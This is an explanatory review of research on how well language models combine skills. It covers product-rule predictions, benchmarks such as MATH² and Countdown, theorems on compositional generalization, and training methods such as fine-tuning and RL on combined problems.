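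One weakness is that most MATH questions, like the earlier one about the inscribed circle, already need more than one skill. Suppose a typical MATH question needs three skills and a model is 90% reliable at each. Its MATH score is then 0.9³, or 73%. Squaring that gives 0.9⁶, or 53%, which is the product rule's prediction for six skills. A good fit to the square suggests that a MATH² question is about as hard as getting two MATH questions right, however many skills each MATH question needs.

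The reviewers also helped decide how hard the set would be. They kept a question only if it was difficult enough, sometimes after checking how leading models approached it, and often favoured questions that models had failed. They changed the question, the solution or both in 130 of the 210 pairs (61.9%), but changed the question itself in only 59.

Some of these changes made a question harder without adding a skill to the list. One question was to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime divisors of 15⁴ + 16⁴, which a model can calculate directly. The reviewers changed it to the sum of the two smallest prime divisors of 23¹⁷ + 17¹⁷. That number is too large to work with directly, but aⁿ + bⁿ is divisible by a + b when n is odd. The number is therefore divisible by 40, and so by 2 and 5. It is not divisible by 3, so the answer is 7. If the reviewers had been more lenient, models would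 have scored above the square.

Scores also depend heavily on which model wrote the questions, even though every question combines two skills. GPT-4 Turbo scored 63% on questions written by Claude 3 Opus, 48% on its own and 39% on those written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its overall score of 49.5% is close to 52%, the square of its MATH score, partly because of how many questions each model contributed.

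The predictions fit less well in a fairer comparison. The skills in MATH² aren't equally common, so the researchers selected 2,983 MATH questions with a similar mix of skills and tested five models on them. All five did better on these questions than on MATH as a whole, which raises their predicted scores on MATH². GPT-4 Turbo's prediction rises to 57%, and the gap between its predicted and actual scores grows from 2 points to 7. GPT-4 Omni, which had almost matched its prediction, now falls 4 points short. All five models score below their predictions, as they would if combining skills added its own difficulty.

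Selection for difficulty doesn't fully explain these scores. Suppose the reviewers had made every question harder by the same amount on the LLTM's difficulty scale. An increase that lowers GPT-4 Omni's score from 77.5% to 60.3% would lower Llama-3-8B's from 22.7% to 11.4%. Llama-3-8B actually scored 5.2%, close to the 5.1% that the square predicts. The square is therefore a useful rule of thumb for questions like these, but its fit doesn't show how many skills the questions require.

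### The accuracy law

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, apply the same idea to steps instead of skills. They define the complexity κ of a question as the smallest number of elementary steps in any valid solution. Their accuracy law is a hypothesis about an ideal reasoning model:

accuracy = e^(−λκ).

Here λ is a constant that depends on the model. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, then λ = −ln p. For p = 99%, λ is about 0.01, and the chance of success on a 50-step question is 61%, as in the table of the product rule.

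Calculating κ is usually impossible because it requires finding the shortest possible solution, so Zhang and colleagues test two consequences of the law instead. The first is that accuracy should fall as questions get longer. They wrote 40 question templates and made 30 versions of each, repeating the same operation from 1 to 30 times. Accuracy fell for all ten models, with overall rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.98. But a rank correlation only measures whether accuracy falls, so these results don't show that the decline is exponential.

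The second consequence is the product rule. A model that gets one question right 80% of the time and an unrelated one 70% of the time should get both right 56% of the time. The researchers took 250 pairs of MATH questions from different subjects and asked each model to answer the two in order. For each pair, they compared the logarithm of the joint accuracy with the rule's prediction, which is the sum of the logarithms for the separate questions. They added up the absolute differences and divided by the sum of the predictions' absolute values, so a perfect fit scores 0. The ten models scored between 0.69 and 2.37, and the paper concludes that they don't follow the rule.

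Some of that is noise, because each accuracy came from only eight answers. A model that was right 90% of the time on every question and followed the product rule exactly would still score about 0.9 on this measure. Four of the ten models scored below that. The other six scored 1.17 or higher and probably break the rule.

A model can fail at a combination of questions even when it has the skills to solve each one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved two questions every time when it got them separately, one about choosing cookies and one about the remainder of a polynomial. It wrote an average of about 2,200 tokens of reasoning for the first and 3,500 for the second. When it got both together, it wrote only about 730 tokens in total and solved both 25% of the time. The researchers then trained it on correct answers to pairs of questions, with reasoning about as long as for the two questions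 combined. Afterwards it wrote 4,300 tokens and solved both 87.5% of the time.

These pairs test whether success on one question is independent of success on the other. Neither answer feeds into the other, and the model doesn't have to work out how they fit together. Multiplying the two success rates fails to predict success even on these pairs, which is a bad sign for using it on problems where one skill depends on another.

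### Do separate demands add up or compound?

A problem may also be hard for reasons other than the skills it requires, such as when the solver must find scattered facts in a long document. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) studies how such demands combine, using 6,550 questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. It measures three properties of each question. Scope is the share of the document that the solver needs, dispersion is how widely that evidence is spread, and reasoning depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. The question "Which film was released first, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*?" has a depth of 2, because the solver can look up the two dates in either order but needs both before comparing them.

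The four models tested included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Raising a question's scope from the 25th to the 75th percentile for its task lowered the expected score by 2.1 points. The same change lowered it by 1.6 points for depth, 1.1 for dispersion and 1.7 for document length.

The abstract describes difficulty as compounding across these properties, but the paper's results mostly fit simple addition of the effects. Questions that were above the median on all three properties, but extreme on none, scored 5.4 points below the average for their task and model. Adding the separate effects predicted most of that gap, and the remaining 1.5 points could easily be chance.

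The effects add up on the log-odds scale, so each demand multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. The product rule multiplies the probability instead. For example, a model that succeeds 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. A demand that halves the odds lowers its success rate to 82%, and three such demands lower it to 53%. If the first demand had the same effect under the product rule, three would lower the success rate to 68%. For a model that rarely succeeds, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

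Some difficulties do compound in the data. Longer documents lowered scores by 2.0 points when the evidence was widely dispersed and by 1.1 when it was close together, a larger difference than chance would explain. Deep reasoning over dispersed evidence also looked unusually hard, at 8.0 points below average. But 62% of those questions came from one source, SciTrek, and most of the extra difficulty disappeared without it.

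All these effects are small. Adding the three properties to a formula that already included the task, the model and the document length reduced its prediction error by only 0.6%. Reasoning depth is also hard to measure, since the two language models that labeled it agreed exactly on only 66% of questions. Noisy labels like these tend to make an effect look smaller than it is.

### Why counting skills is not enough

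The Countdown study by Park and colleagues compares problems that have the same number of steps but different solutions. With four numbers, every solution uses three operators. If each operator had a fixed success rate, the product rule would predict the same success rate for any two solutions that use the same operators, in any order.

Park and colleagues needed a balanced set of puzzles. Programs usually generate Countdown puzzles by choosing operators at random and keeping those with a whole-number target below 100, which favours addition. In one such dataset, 18 of the 114 possible forms of solution could not solve any of the 10,000 puzzles sampled. Park and colleagues instead chose the form first and then looked for numbers that fitted, which gave them about 419,000 training puzzles. They used RL to train versions of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.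 The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for correct formatting.

The table gives the models' average accuracy on new puzzles over 32 attempts and the share of puzzles they solved at least once in those attempts.

| Numbers in the puzzle | 1.5B, average | 1.5B, at least once | 7B, average | 7B, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (in training) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 (in training) | 82% | 93% | 86% | 98% |
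| 5 (not in training) | 36% | 68% | 46% | 75% |
| 6 (not in training) | 10% | 41% | 17% | 45% |

The 1.5B model did learn to handle longer puzzles, since before this training it solved only 2% of the five-number ones even once in 32 attempts. But its accuracy still fell much faster than the product rule predicts. An average of 82% with three operators implies about 94% per operator, which would give 77% with four operators and 72% with five, but the model scored 36% and 10%. The arithmetic gets only slightly longer, but the number of possible forms grows from 96 with four numbers to 558 with five and 3,494 with six, so the right one is harder to find.

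Park and colleagues also measured how often the 1.5B model correctly used the forms they had left out of training, A/B + C and 14 related forms with four numbers. For each form, they gave the model 1,024 attempts at each of ten puzzles that called for it.

| Form absent from training | Correct uses before training | Correct uses after training |
|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
| A/B + C/D | 24 | 7,159 |
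| A/(B + C) + D | 0 | 619 |
| (A/B + C) × D | 4 | 147 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 21 |

The model learned when to use forms for which it had never been rewarded. But the counts in the last four rows, which all have three operators, range from 21 to 7,159. Someone who knew only that these were unseen combinations with k = 3 could not have predicted which ones the model would succeed on.

### Planning ahead

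The shape of a solution explains part of the difference. Park and colleagues classify solutions by how many of the four numbers are on each side of the last operation. A balanced solution has two on each side, a left-heavy one has three on the left, and a right-heavy one has three on the right. The table shows how often a model's answers of each shape were correct when the last operation was division.

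| Shape | Example | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | (A + B)/(C − D) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | (A/B − C)/D | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy | A/(B − C/D) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Balanced solutions have an advantage because the solver can work out the two halves separately. The other two shapes both require three operations in a row, but the right-heavy one is harder, especially for the smallest model.

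Park and colleagues think this is because a language model writes from left to right. One way to make 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3 is 8/(3 − 8/3). The model has to write "8/" before the bracket, but starting that way makes sense only if it has already computed that the bracket will equal ⅓. In a left-heavy solution, the model writes the complicated part first and can then choose the last operation to fit the result.

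In a test of this, the 3B model wrote the operator before both numbers, as in div(8, sub(3, div(8, 3))), so it had to choose the last operation first, whichever side was more complicated. Most of the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy solutions disappeared, which is good evidence that planning ahead matters. Balanced solutions remained the easiest.

The order of difficulty also depends on the training method. On four-number puzzles, the 1.5B model mastered right-heavy solutions first and balanced ones last when it was trained to imitate correct answers instead of with RL. Predicting the difficulty of a combination therefore requires knowing how the model learned as well as the combination's shape. The gap between left-heavy and right-heavy solutions was also small for the 7B model, and it reversed slightly when subtraction was the last operation, at 84% and 86%.

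### From puzzles to proofs

Park and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Some proofs begin by splitting the goal in two. For example, a proof of "A if and only if B" can show that A implies B and then that B implies A. Park and colleagues called a proof balanced if the first part took 40% to 60% of the steps, left-heavy if it took more, and right-heavy if it took less.

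The model studied is Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which was trained on example proofs and then with RL. The first two rows below cover the same kind of problem. The third row covers theorems from elsewhere, whose published proofs were split about equally among the three shapes.

| Proofs | Balanced | Left-heavy | Right-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples the model learned from | 51% | 14% | 35% |
| The model's proofs of similar problems | 56% | 16% | 29% |
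| The model's proofs of other theorems | 68% | 19% | 13% |

The model writes fewer right-heavy proofs than its training examples contain, as one would expect if they were harder to write correctly. But these figures don't measure how often proofs of each shape succeed. The researchers compared the model's proofs with the training examples because the version of the model from before RL isn't public.

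Planning ahead is also a less natural explanation here. In Countdown, the solver chooses the last operation and may choose badly, but an "if and only if" theorem already comes in two halves, and the solver can usually prove the first without having planned the second. A better test would compare how often the model proves theorems whose proofs have equal length but different shapes.

Anyone predicting success on a new task can still use the product rule as a baseline. The next step is to test the model on a few dozen combined problems whose solutions are shaped like those of the real task, and to divide its success rate by the rule's prediction. If the rule predicts 77% and the model gets 40%, the ratio is about 0.5. That ratio is a reasonable correction for other problems of the same length and shape, but the Countdown results suggest it could be far off for a different shape, even with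 the same number of skills.

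## How to check whether a theorem covers the case

A theorem could do better than a correction measured on a few dozen problems, because it guarantees success on every combination that meets its assumptions, including combinations nobody has tested. Researchers have proved several theorems about compositional generalization. To use one, we have to check whether its assumptions hold for the model and task. The most important assumption is usually about how the parts combine.

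### Three cells and a fourth

Suppose a task has two factors, a and b, with two possible values each, and the training data contain three of the four combinations.

| | b = 4 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 2 | 8 | 10 |
| a = 3 | 12 | ? |

If the output is a sum of one term for a and one term for b, then changing b from 4 to 5 always adds the same amount. The three known cells then fix the fourth:

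f(3, 5) = f(3, 4) + f(2, 5) − f(2, 4) = 12 + 10 − 8 = 14.

The numbers in the table are products, so the missing one is 3 × 5 = 15. The sum leaves out an interaction term, which is 0 in the three known cells and 1 in the fourth. The training data don't constrain that term, so the fourth cell could be anything, even though the data contain both values of a and both values of b.

An assumption about how the factors combine solves the problem. If the output is a product, the fourth cell must be 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. This is the same calculation as before, with logarithms in place of the numbers.

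*A General Theory for Compositional Generalization* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says a task has a generative effect when the effect of changing one factor depends on the other, as in multiplication. It proves that a task without such effects is solvable if the training data include every value of each factor and show what changing each one does. For tasks with generative effects, it suggests redefining the factors, as taking logarithms does here, or finding new methods that model the interaction.

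They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem about methods that fit the training data perfectly and have equally many candidate functions, including one for the true rule. If we add up each method's chances of finding the right rule over every possible combining rule, all of these methods get the same total, so none is best across all rules. In the table, if the missing cell is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, every guess has a 1% chance of being right.

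This theorem gives absurd combining rules as much weight as sensible ones, unlike real mathematics, so it doesn't imply that models will fail on real problems. It does imply that any guarantee of success requires an assumption about the combining rule.

### What an additive rule covers

Without further assumptions, even a two-layer neural network has no guarantee outside the range of its training data, as Dong and Ma (2022) note in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*. They study models that add up one function of any form for each feature. Such a model can extend to new combinations of seen values if the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, which roughly means that the features must not be almost perfectly correlated. Dong and Ma call their assumptions "stylized".

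A table with ten rows and ten columns shows why lockstep is a problem. Suppose the value in each cell is the sum of a row term and a column term. If the training data contain only the ten diagonal cells, they cover every row and every column, but they don't determine any of the other 90 cells, because no two diagonal cells share a row term or a column term. If the data contain the first row and the first column instead, those 19 cells determine all 100. So even when we know that the rule is additive, the training data have to include combinations that link the parts together, as well as every part.

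Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, extend this idea to classifying images. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. Suppose the training data lack waterbirds on land. We can write each combination as four numbers that record whether the image has a waterbird, a landbird, water and land. The missing combination is then

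(1, 0, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1, 0),

or landbird on land, minus landbird on water, plus waterbird on water. The weights +1, −1 and +1 are the same as in the table of numbers. All the combinations that one can reach in this way, with weights that add up to 1, form what Mahajan and colleagues call the discrete affine hull of the training data.

Their theorem assumes that each attribute adds its own term to the logarithm of an image's probability, apart from a constant for each combination. A model of this form that is exactly right on the training combinations is also exactly right on every combination in their hull. They also prove that no such guarantee is possible outside the hull.

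The hull grows quickly as combinations are added. With m attributes that have d values each, the hull of 2c(md + d log d) randomly chosen combinations covers all dᵐ with probability above 1 − 1/c, provided d is large enough. For five attributes with ten values each, the formula gives about 1,460 of the 100,000 combinations for a 90% chance of covering them all (c = 10).

If real data met the assumptions exactly, and the classifier learned the training groups perfectly, leaving a group out of training would not lower accuracy. Mahajan and colleagues tested this by removing one group at a time from the training data and measuring accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst.

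| Data and method | No group missing | One group missing |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 62.3% | 43.0% |
| Waterbirds, their method | 86.0% | 78.7% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences), ordinary training | 68.0% | 7.5% |
| MultiNLI, their method | 74.7% | 58.7% |

The theory clearly helped, but accuracy still fell by 16 points on sentences, so a theorem whose assumptions hold only approximately gives an approximate guarantee at best. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) goes beyond additive models by allowing some interactions, but it needs extra assumptions, for example about how noise enters the data.

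### When the combining rule is known

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow combining rules that are not sums. They write the task as

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φₖ(zₖ)),

where each φ processes one part and C combines the results. In their experiments, the task is to draw two simple shapes from a description of their positions, sizes, forms and colours. Each φ draws one shape, and C lays one over the other, so the front shape can hide part of the back one.

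They prove that a model which matches the true process on the training data will also match it on every new combination, under these assumptions:

- The model uses the same C as the true process.
- Every setting of each part occurs in training.
- The training data vary enough to reveal each part completely. If the two shapes are always in nearly the same place, some of the back shape always stays hidden.
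- The functions are smooth, and the model's parts agree with the true ones at one starting point.

The table shows how well their models drew all combinations. A score (R²) of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always drawing the average image.

| Model and training data | Score |
|---|---|
| One network without a built-in C | −0.50 |
| Built-in C, with enough variation in training | 0.95 |
| Built-in C, but some positions missing from training | 0.90 |
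| Built-in C, but parts of the back shape always hidden | 0.59 |
| Built-in C with transparency, which breaks the third assumption | 0.98 |

The network without a built-in C scored 0.95 on combinations like those in training, so testing it on those combinations did not reveal a problem. When positions were missing, the errors occurred at exactly those positions. But the model with transparency did best, even though no training data could satisfy the third assumption for it. The assumptions are therefore not necessary for success, though they are sufficient.

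Wiedemer and colleagues give language as an example where nobody knows C in advance and the model has to learn it. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover an ordinary language model, no matter how good its training data is.

### A necessary and sufficient condition

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for provable success, with a proof checked in Lean. The paper's smallest example uses XOR, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The task is to compute z = x₁ XOR x₂ and then y = z XOR x₃. Training covers six of the eight possible inputs and leaves out 100 and 110, so x₁ = 1 never occurs with x₃ = 0.

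Li's condition has three requirements. The model must have the same structure as the task, so here one part of the network receives only x₁ and x₂ and passes its result to a second part, which also receives x₃. That result must always show whether z is 0 or 1, and it must contain no other information. If it also recorded x₁, the second part would have to handle x₁ = 1 with x₃ = 0, a combination that was absent from its training data.

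A network that met all three requirements got both unseen inputs right in all 25 runs. When any one requirement was missing, it got both wrong every time. To make the result ambiguous, Li removed 001 and 011 from the training data. The other four examples still contain every input that either part needs, but this was not enough, because the network can now fit them by passing on x₂ and ignoring x₁, which gives the wrong answer for both 100 and 110.

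The necessity half of the theorem assumes that a model can't provably generalize unless every input to each of its parts occurred in training, or something equivalent holds. It therefore limits what one can prove about a model, but is little help in predicting how well the model will do. As Li notes, a network could start with the right parameters by luck and succeed without meeting any condition on its training. The Lean proof shows that the theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but someone still has to show that a given model satisfies them.

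The requirement about structure is the hardest to satisfy, because someone has to know the task's structure in advance, and that structure can change from one problem to the next. *What makes Models Compositional?* (Ram, Klinger and Gray, 2024) defines a compositional function by a graph of steps that can be different for every input. Finding the right graph is much of the work in solving a hard mathematics problem, so a theorem that starts from the correct graph assumes that the right skills have already been selected.

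### The joints between skills

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's written reasoning as a series of choices about which skill to apply and which earlier results to feed into it. Its theorem covers a new problem if every local connection between these choices has occurred somewhere in training. Roughly, if training contains skill A feeding into B and B feeding into C, the model can chain all three. A similar theorem in *Learning by Analogy* (2025) requires the settings that determine each hidden variable to have occurred together in some training combination.

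A problem that needs only two skills has only one connection between skills. If that connection occurred in training, the combination is hardly new, and if it didn't, the theorem doesn't apply. These results can cover longer arrangements of familiar pairs, but they can't guarantee that a model will combine two skills it hasn't seen combined before. Kong and colleagues also found that training on composed examples helped more than training on isolated skills, as one would expect if models have to learn the connections.

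### Learning from easy and hard examples together

Most of these theorems assume a model that already fits its training data. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) ask in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* whether training will find such a model. They have in mind questions that combine facts from the prompt with facts the model has to know already. For example, a prompt says that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and asks what day John plays. To answer, the model has to know that quarterbacks play football.

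Their k-fold composition task turns this into a chain of lookups. There are N items and 2k lists, each of which sends every item to a different item or to itself, with no two items going to the same place. The k hidden lists, π₁ to πₖ, stay the same in every example, and the model never sees them. The other k lists, σ₁ to σₖ, are in the prompt and change each time. Starting from an item x, the solver uses the lists in turn:

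f(σ, x) = σₖ(πₖ(… σ₁(π₁(x)) …)).

Suppose N is 3, k is 2 and x is 1. If π₁ sends 1 to 2, σ₁ sends 2 to 3, π₂ sends 3 to 1 and σ₂ sends 1 to 2, the answer is 2. The model receives σ₁, σ₂, the starting item and the answer, and it has to learn π₁ and π₂ from many such examples.

A Transformer needs only log₂ k + 1 layers for this when k is a power of two. The first layer does one step from every starting point, where a step is one hidden lookup and one visible one. Each later layer joins two results from the layer before, so for k = 16, the five layers handle 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps.

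#### Hard examples alone

Wang and colleagues prove that this solution is very hard to learn from k-step examples alone. Their proof covers statistical query learners, which learn from approximate averages over the data and are a standard stand-in for training by gradient descent. By the usual conversion from precision to sample size, either the computing time or the number of examples must grow at least as fast as N^(ck) for some positive constant c, so doubling k squares the bound. With unlimited computing time, roughly kN log N examples would be enough to identify the hidden lists.

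A partial solution earns almost no credit. Suppose a learner has every hidden list right except one, which it guesses at random. The wrong list usually sends the item to the wrong place, and the later lookups can't correct the error. On average the final answer is right one time in N, the same as a blind guess, so the learner can't tell from the results that its other lists are correct.

#### Adding easier examples

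Easier examples provide that sign. In the curriculum that Wang and colleagues study, the model first trains on single steps from every position in the chain, which teaches it each hidden list separately. It then trains on two steps, four steps and so on up to k. At each stage, one more layer learns to combine two results that the previous layer can already produce. The number of examples the proof requires grows roughly as k⁴N⁶, which is still large, but doubling k now multiplies it by about 16 instead of squaring it.

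The same guarantee holds for training on a mixture of all these lengths from the start. A later layer gets almost no useful signal until the layer before it works, so the layers still learn in order. In an experiment with a more standard Transformer, a model learned the four-step task from a mixture of 100,000 examples with one, two and four steps, while a model trained only on four-step examples failed to learn it.

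Both the curriculum and the mixture include examples with all k steps. The theorem therefore explains how easy examples help a model learn from hard ones, but it does not show that a model trained on up to four steps will solve eight-step problems. In the proof's set-up, such a model would fail, because each layer has its own weights and the layer that joins two four-step results learns only from eight-step examples. Without those examples, that layer spreads its attention evenly over all positions, and its output contains no information about the answer.

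So the theorem is useful to someone who has correct answers to some hard problems and wants to learn more from them, but not to someone who has answers only to easy ones. The proof also fixes some of the network's weights in advance. A language model that writes out its steps might use one procedure for every length, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### A checklist for two skills

The table applies the assumptions to an example, finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two polynomials. In this example, the model has trained separately on integer GCDs and polynomial roots, and it solves the problem by factoring both polynomials and picking out the shared factors. No single theorem needs all the assumptions.

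| Condition | In this problem | Can one check it for a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training covers every part | Partly: the model may have compared factors of numbers but not of polynomials | Mostly, by testing each skill alone |
| The model uses the right combining rule | Unknown: nothing forces it to factor and compare | Rarely, unless a person supplies the plan |
| Seen combinations link to the new one | No: training never joins these two skills | Only with access to all the training data |
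| Intermediate results are unambiguous and contain nothing extra | Unknown | Partly, by inspecting the model's internals |
| The model is exact on its training data | Unlikely | Yes, by measuring errors on a sample, and most models will fail |
| Training includes problems at full difficulty | No | Only with access to all the training data |

It can be unclear whether the first condition holds. A model that can compare the prime factors of two integers might not be able to compare lists of factors that include x² + 1. Li counts two inputs as the same if the model can't tell them apart in the relevant respect, so a model that represents both x² + 1 and the number 7 as "a factor" would already have the skill it needs. Asking the model to compare the factors of polynomials that are already factored would settle whether it has the skill, but not how it represents the factors.

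Looking inside the model could help check the fourth condition. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives properties that an image model's internal representations need for ideal generalization. Researchers can look for such properties in a model whose weights are public, but outsiders can't inspect most commercial models this way. For mathematical reasoning, it's also much less clear which intermediate results to look for.

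Some two-skill problems come closer to meeting the conditions. Suppose the task is to find the GCD of 84 and 36, which is 12, and then count the divisors of the result, which gives 6. A person can do the first step in one prompt and then ask for the number of divisors of 12 in a fresh prompt. The person has then chosen the right steps in the right order, the intermediate result is unambiguous, and the second prompt contains nothing extra. If the model always finds the GCD correctly and always counts the divisors of the result correctly, the procedure must succeed. But because the person combined the steps, this guarantee doesn't show whether the model could have found the plan itself.

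No theorem in this section gives a guarantee for the polynomial problem. Arora and Goyal's theory does not require a known combining rule, but it covers only averages over random combinations.

When a condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees success, but the model may still succeed. Small networks trained from scratch often did fail when conditions were broken, as in all of Li's tests. But language models break most of these conditions and still solve many problems that combine skills, such as those in MATH². Failed conditions are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting failure. Here, it is doubtful whether the model can compare polynomial factors and whether it will try factoring at all. Testing each with a few dozen new problems would be more informative than any of the theorems.

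## How to train a model to combine skills

Suppose those tests show that a model can factor polynomials and compare lists of factors, but can't put the two together. Its developers could give it more practice at each skill separately, or they could train it on some problems that combine them. Training on combined problems usually works better, although they take more work to write and check. For example, Sun and colleagues found that RL on separate mathematical skills greatly improved each one but did little for problems that needed both.

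### Imitating texts with two or three skills

Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of practice on Skill-Mix, in which a model writes a short text that illustrates k named skills. They trained models to combine 53 literary and rhetorical skills and held out the other 48, which include logic and everyday physics, from the combinations. GPT-4 wrote the training texts, and the researchers kept only those with full marks, which left 4,077 with one skill, 6,277 with two and 3,603 with three. The one-skill texts covered all 101 skills, so the models practised the held-out skills only on their own.

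The table shows how often the models got full marks on held-out skills, counting the best of three attempts.

| Model and training texts | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, no extra training | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| One skill | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One to three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
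| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no extra training | 85% | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| One skill | 97% | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| One or two skills | 97% | 85% | 37% | 17% | 10% |
| One to three skills | 97% | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

Training on texts that combined skills raised LLaMA's success at k = 3 from 4% to 37%, while training on single-skill texts raised it only to 5%. Single-skill training did help at k = 2, probably because LLaMA had been weak at many of the skills. Success at k = 4 and k = 5 stayed low for both models, but it did rise, even though no training text combined that many skills.

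Training on texts that combined more skills also helped more per example. LLaMA trained on 8,000 texts, some with three skills, got full marks on 30% of draws of three skills from all 101 (k = 3). Trained on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills, it got full marks on 17%. The models ranked in the same order when the answers were graded by Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4, which had written the training texts. At k = 3, Claude gave full marks to 7% of answers before training, 14% after training on single-skill texts and 57% after training on all the texts.

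Some of the gain may come from learning the format, since only the combined texts show a model how to fit several skills into a few sentences.

### Rewarding two-step problems

Unlike Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning, RL gives the model no worked examples to imitate. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) tested whether RL can still teach a model to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. One removes repeated neighbouring letters and another removes vowels. Applied in that order, they turn "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "ths".

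In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote solutions to single-function problems, with the function definitions included in the prompts. The researchers then removed the definitions from the prompts and trained the model on its correct solutions, so that it had to remember what each function does. In the second stage, they trained it with RL on one group of functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

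RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on combinations of two stayed below 25%, and on combinations of three or more it was close to zero. After RL on pairs, accuracy was 64% on combinations of two, 27% on three and about 15% on four. If each function worked 90% of the time, the product rule would predict 73% on three, far above the 27% the model reached. Most of its remaining mistakes on combinations of three were errors in single functions. Some functions double the length of the string, so later ones may have received longer strings than the model had practised on.

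Training the model to imitate its own correct answers through next-token prediction worked much less well. With the same two-function problems, it reached 15% on two functions and never more than 2.6% on three. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, saw a similar difference on a symbol-rewriting task, where imitation helped early but then stalled and produced many invalid shortcuts. Other kinds of imitation can work, since Zhao and colleagues' models learned a lot from a stronger model's texts.

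Yuan and colleagues trained a model with RL on single functions and pairs, then tested it on problems that combined five. It beat the model without RL by 4 percentage points with one attempt per problem, and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. This is evidence against the common objection that RL only makes a model more reliable at solutions it could already produce. If that were true, the model without RL should catch up when it gets enough attempts, as it largely did on one- and two-function problems.

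Learning to combine string functions also helped with Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to 20%, and RL that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35%, with no RL on Countdown itself. On four-number puzzles, the best model solved only about 6%. A model that hadn't learned the Countdown basics failed completely, even if it combined string functions well. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise reports that RL taught models to combine remembered facts with facts in the prompt only if they could already handle both kinds.

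### When no attempt succeeds

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. The task is arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 10, which wrap around after 10 and appear under scrambled names. A combined problem uses the answer to one part in the next. For example, part one might be to find the number that gives 5 when multiplied by 5, and part two to find the number that gives 1 when added to that answer. The answers are 1 and 0.

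In one study, researchers first trained a model on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with three to five parts. RL improved accuracy substantially if the worked examples included two-part problems. If they included only the separate kinds of problem, RL did not improve accuracy, even though the model had the individual skills. The researchers concluded that RL extends a model's ability to combine skills but does not teach it from scratch.

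The two studies differ in many ways:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Combined problems in RL | Two functions | Three to five parts |
| Size of RL problem set | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| Attempts per problem | 16 | 8 |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | None | Small |

The depth of the RL problems seems the most likely explanation. These RL methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the better ones, so a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. If a model succeeds 20% of the time, 97% of problems will have at least one success in 16 attempts. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of problems will have a success in eight attempts. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some two-function problems before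 RL, but a model that has never seen a combined problem may never solve one with three parts.

Qu (2026) tested this explanation in *Primitives and Paths* with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying them in that order turns 58214 into 82145 and then 12145. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly, and some then trained on 100 or 300 examples that mixed them. The table shows average accuracy on new mixed problems before and after the same RL training.

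| Mixed examples before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Gemma improved without any mixed examples, apparently because a few lucky successes were enough to start learning. Qu checked the 2,000 problems used for RL and found that Gemma had solved six of them at least once in 64 attempts before training. It had solved none of the 150 test problems, so a developer should look for successes on the RL problems themselves.

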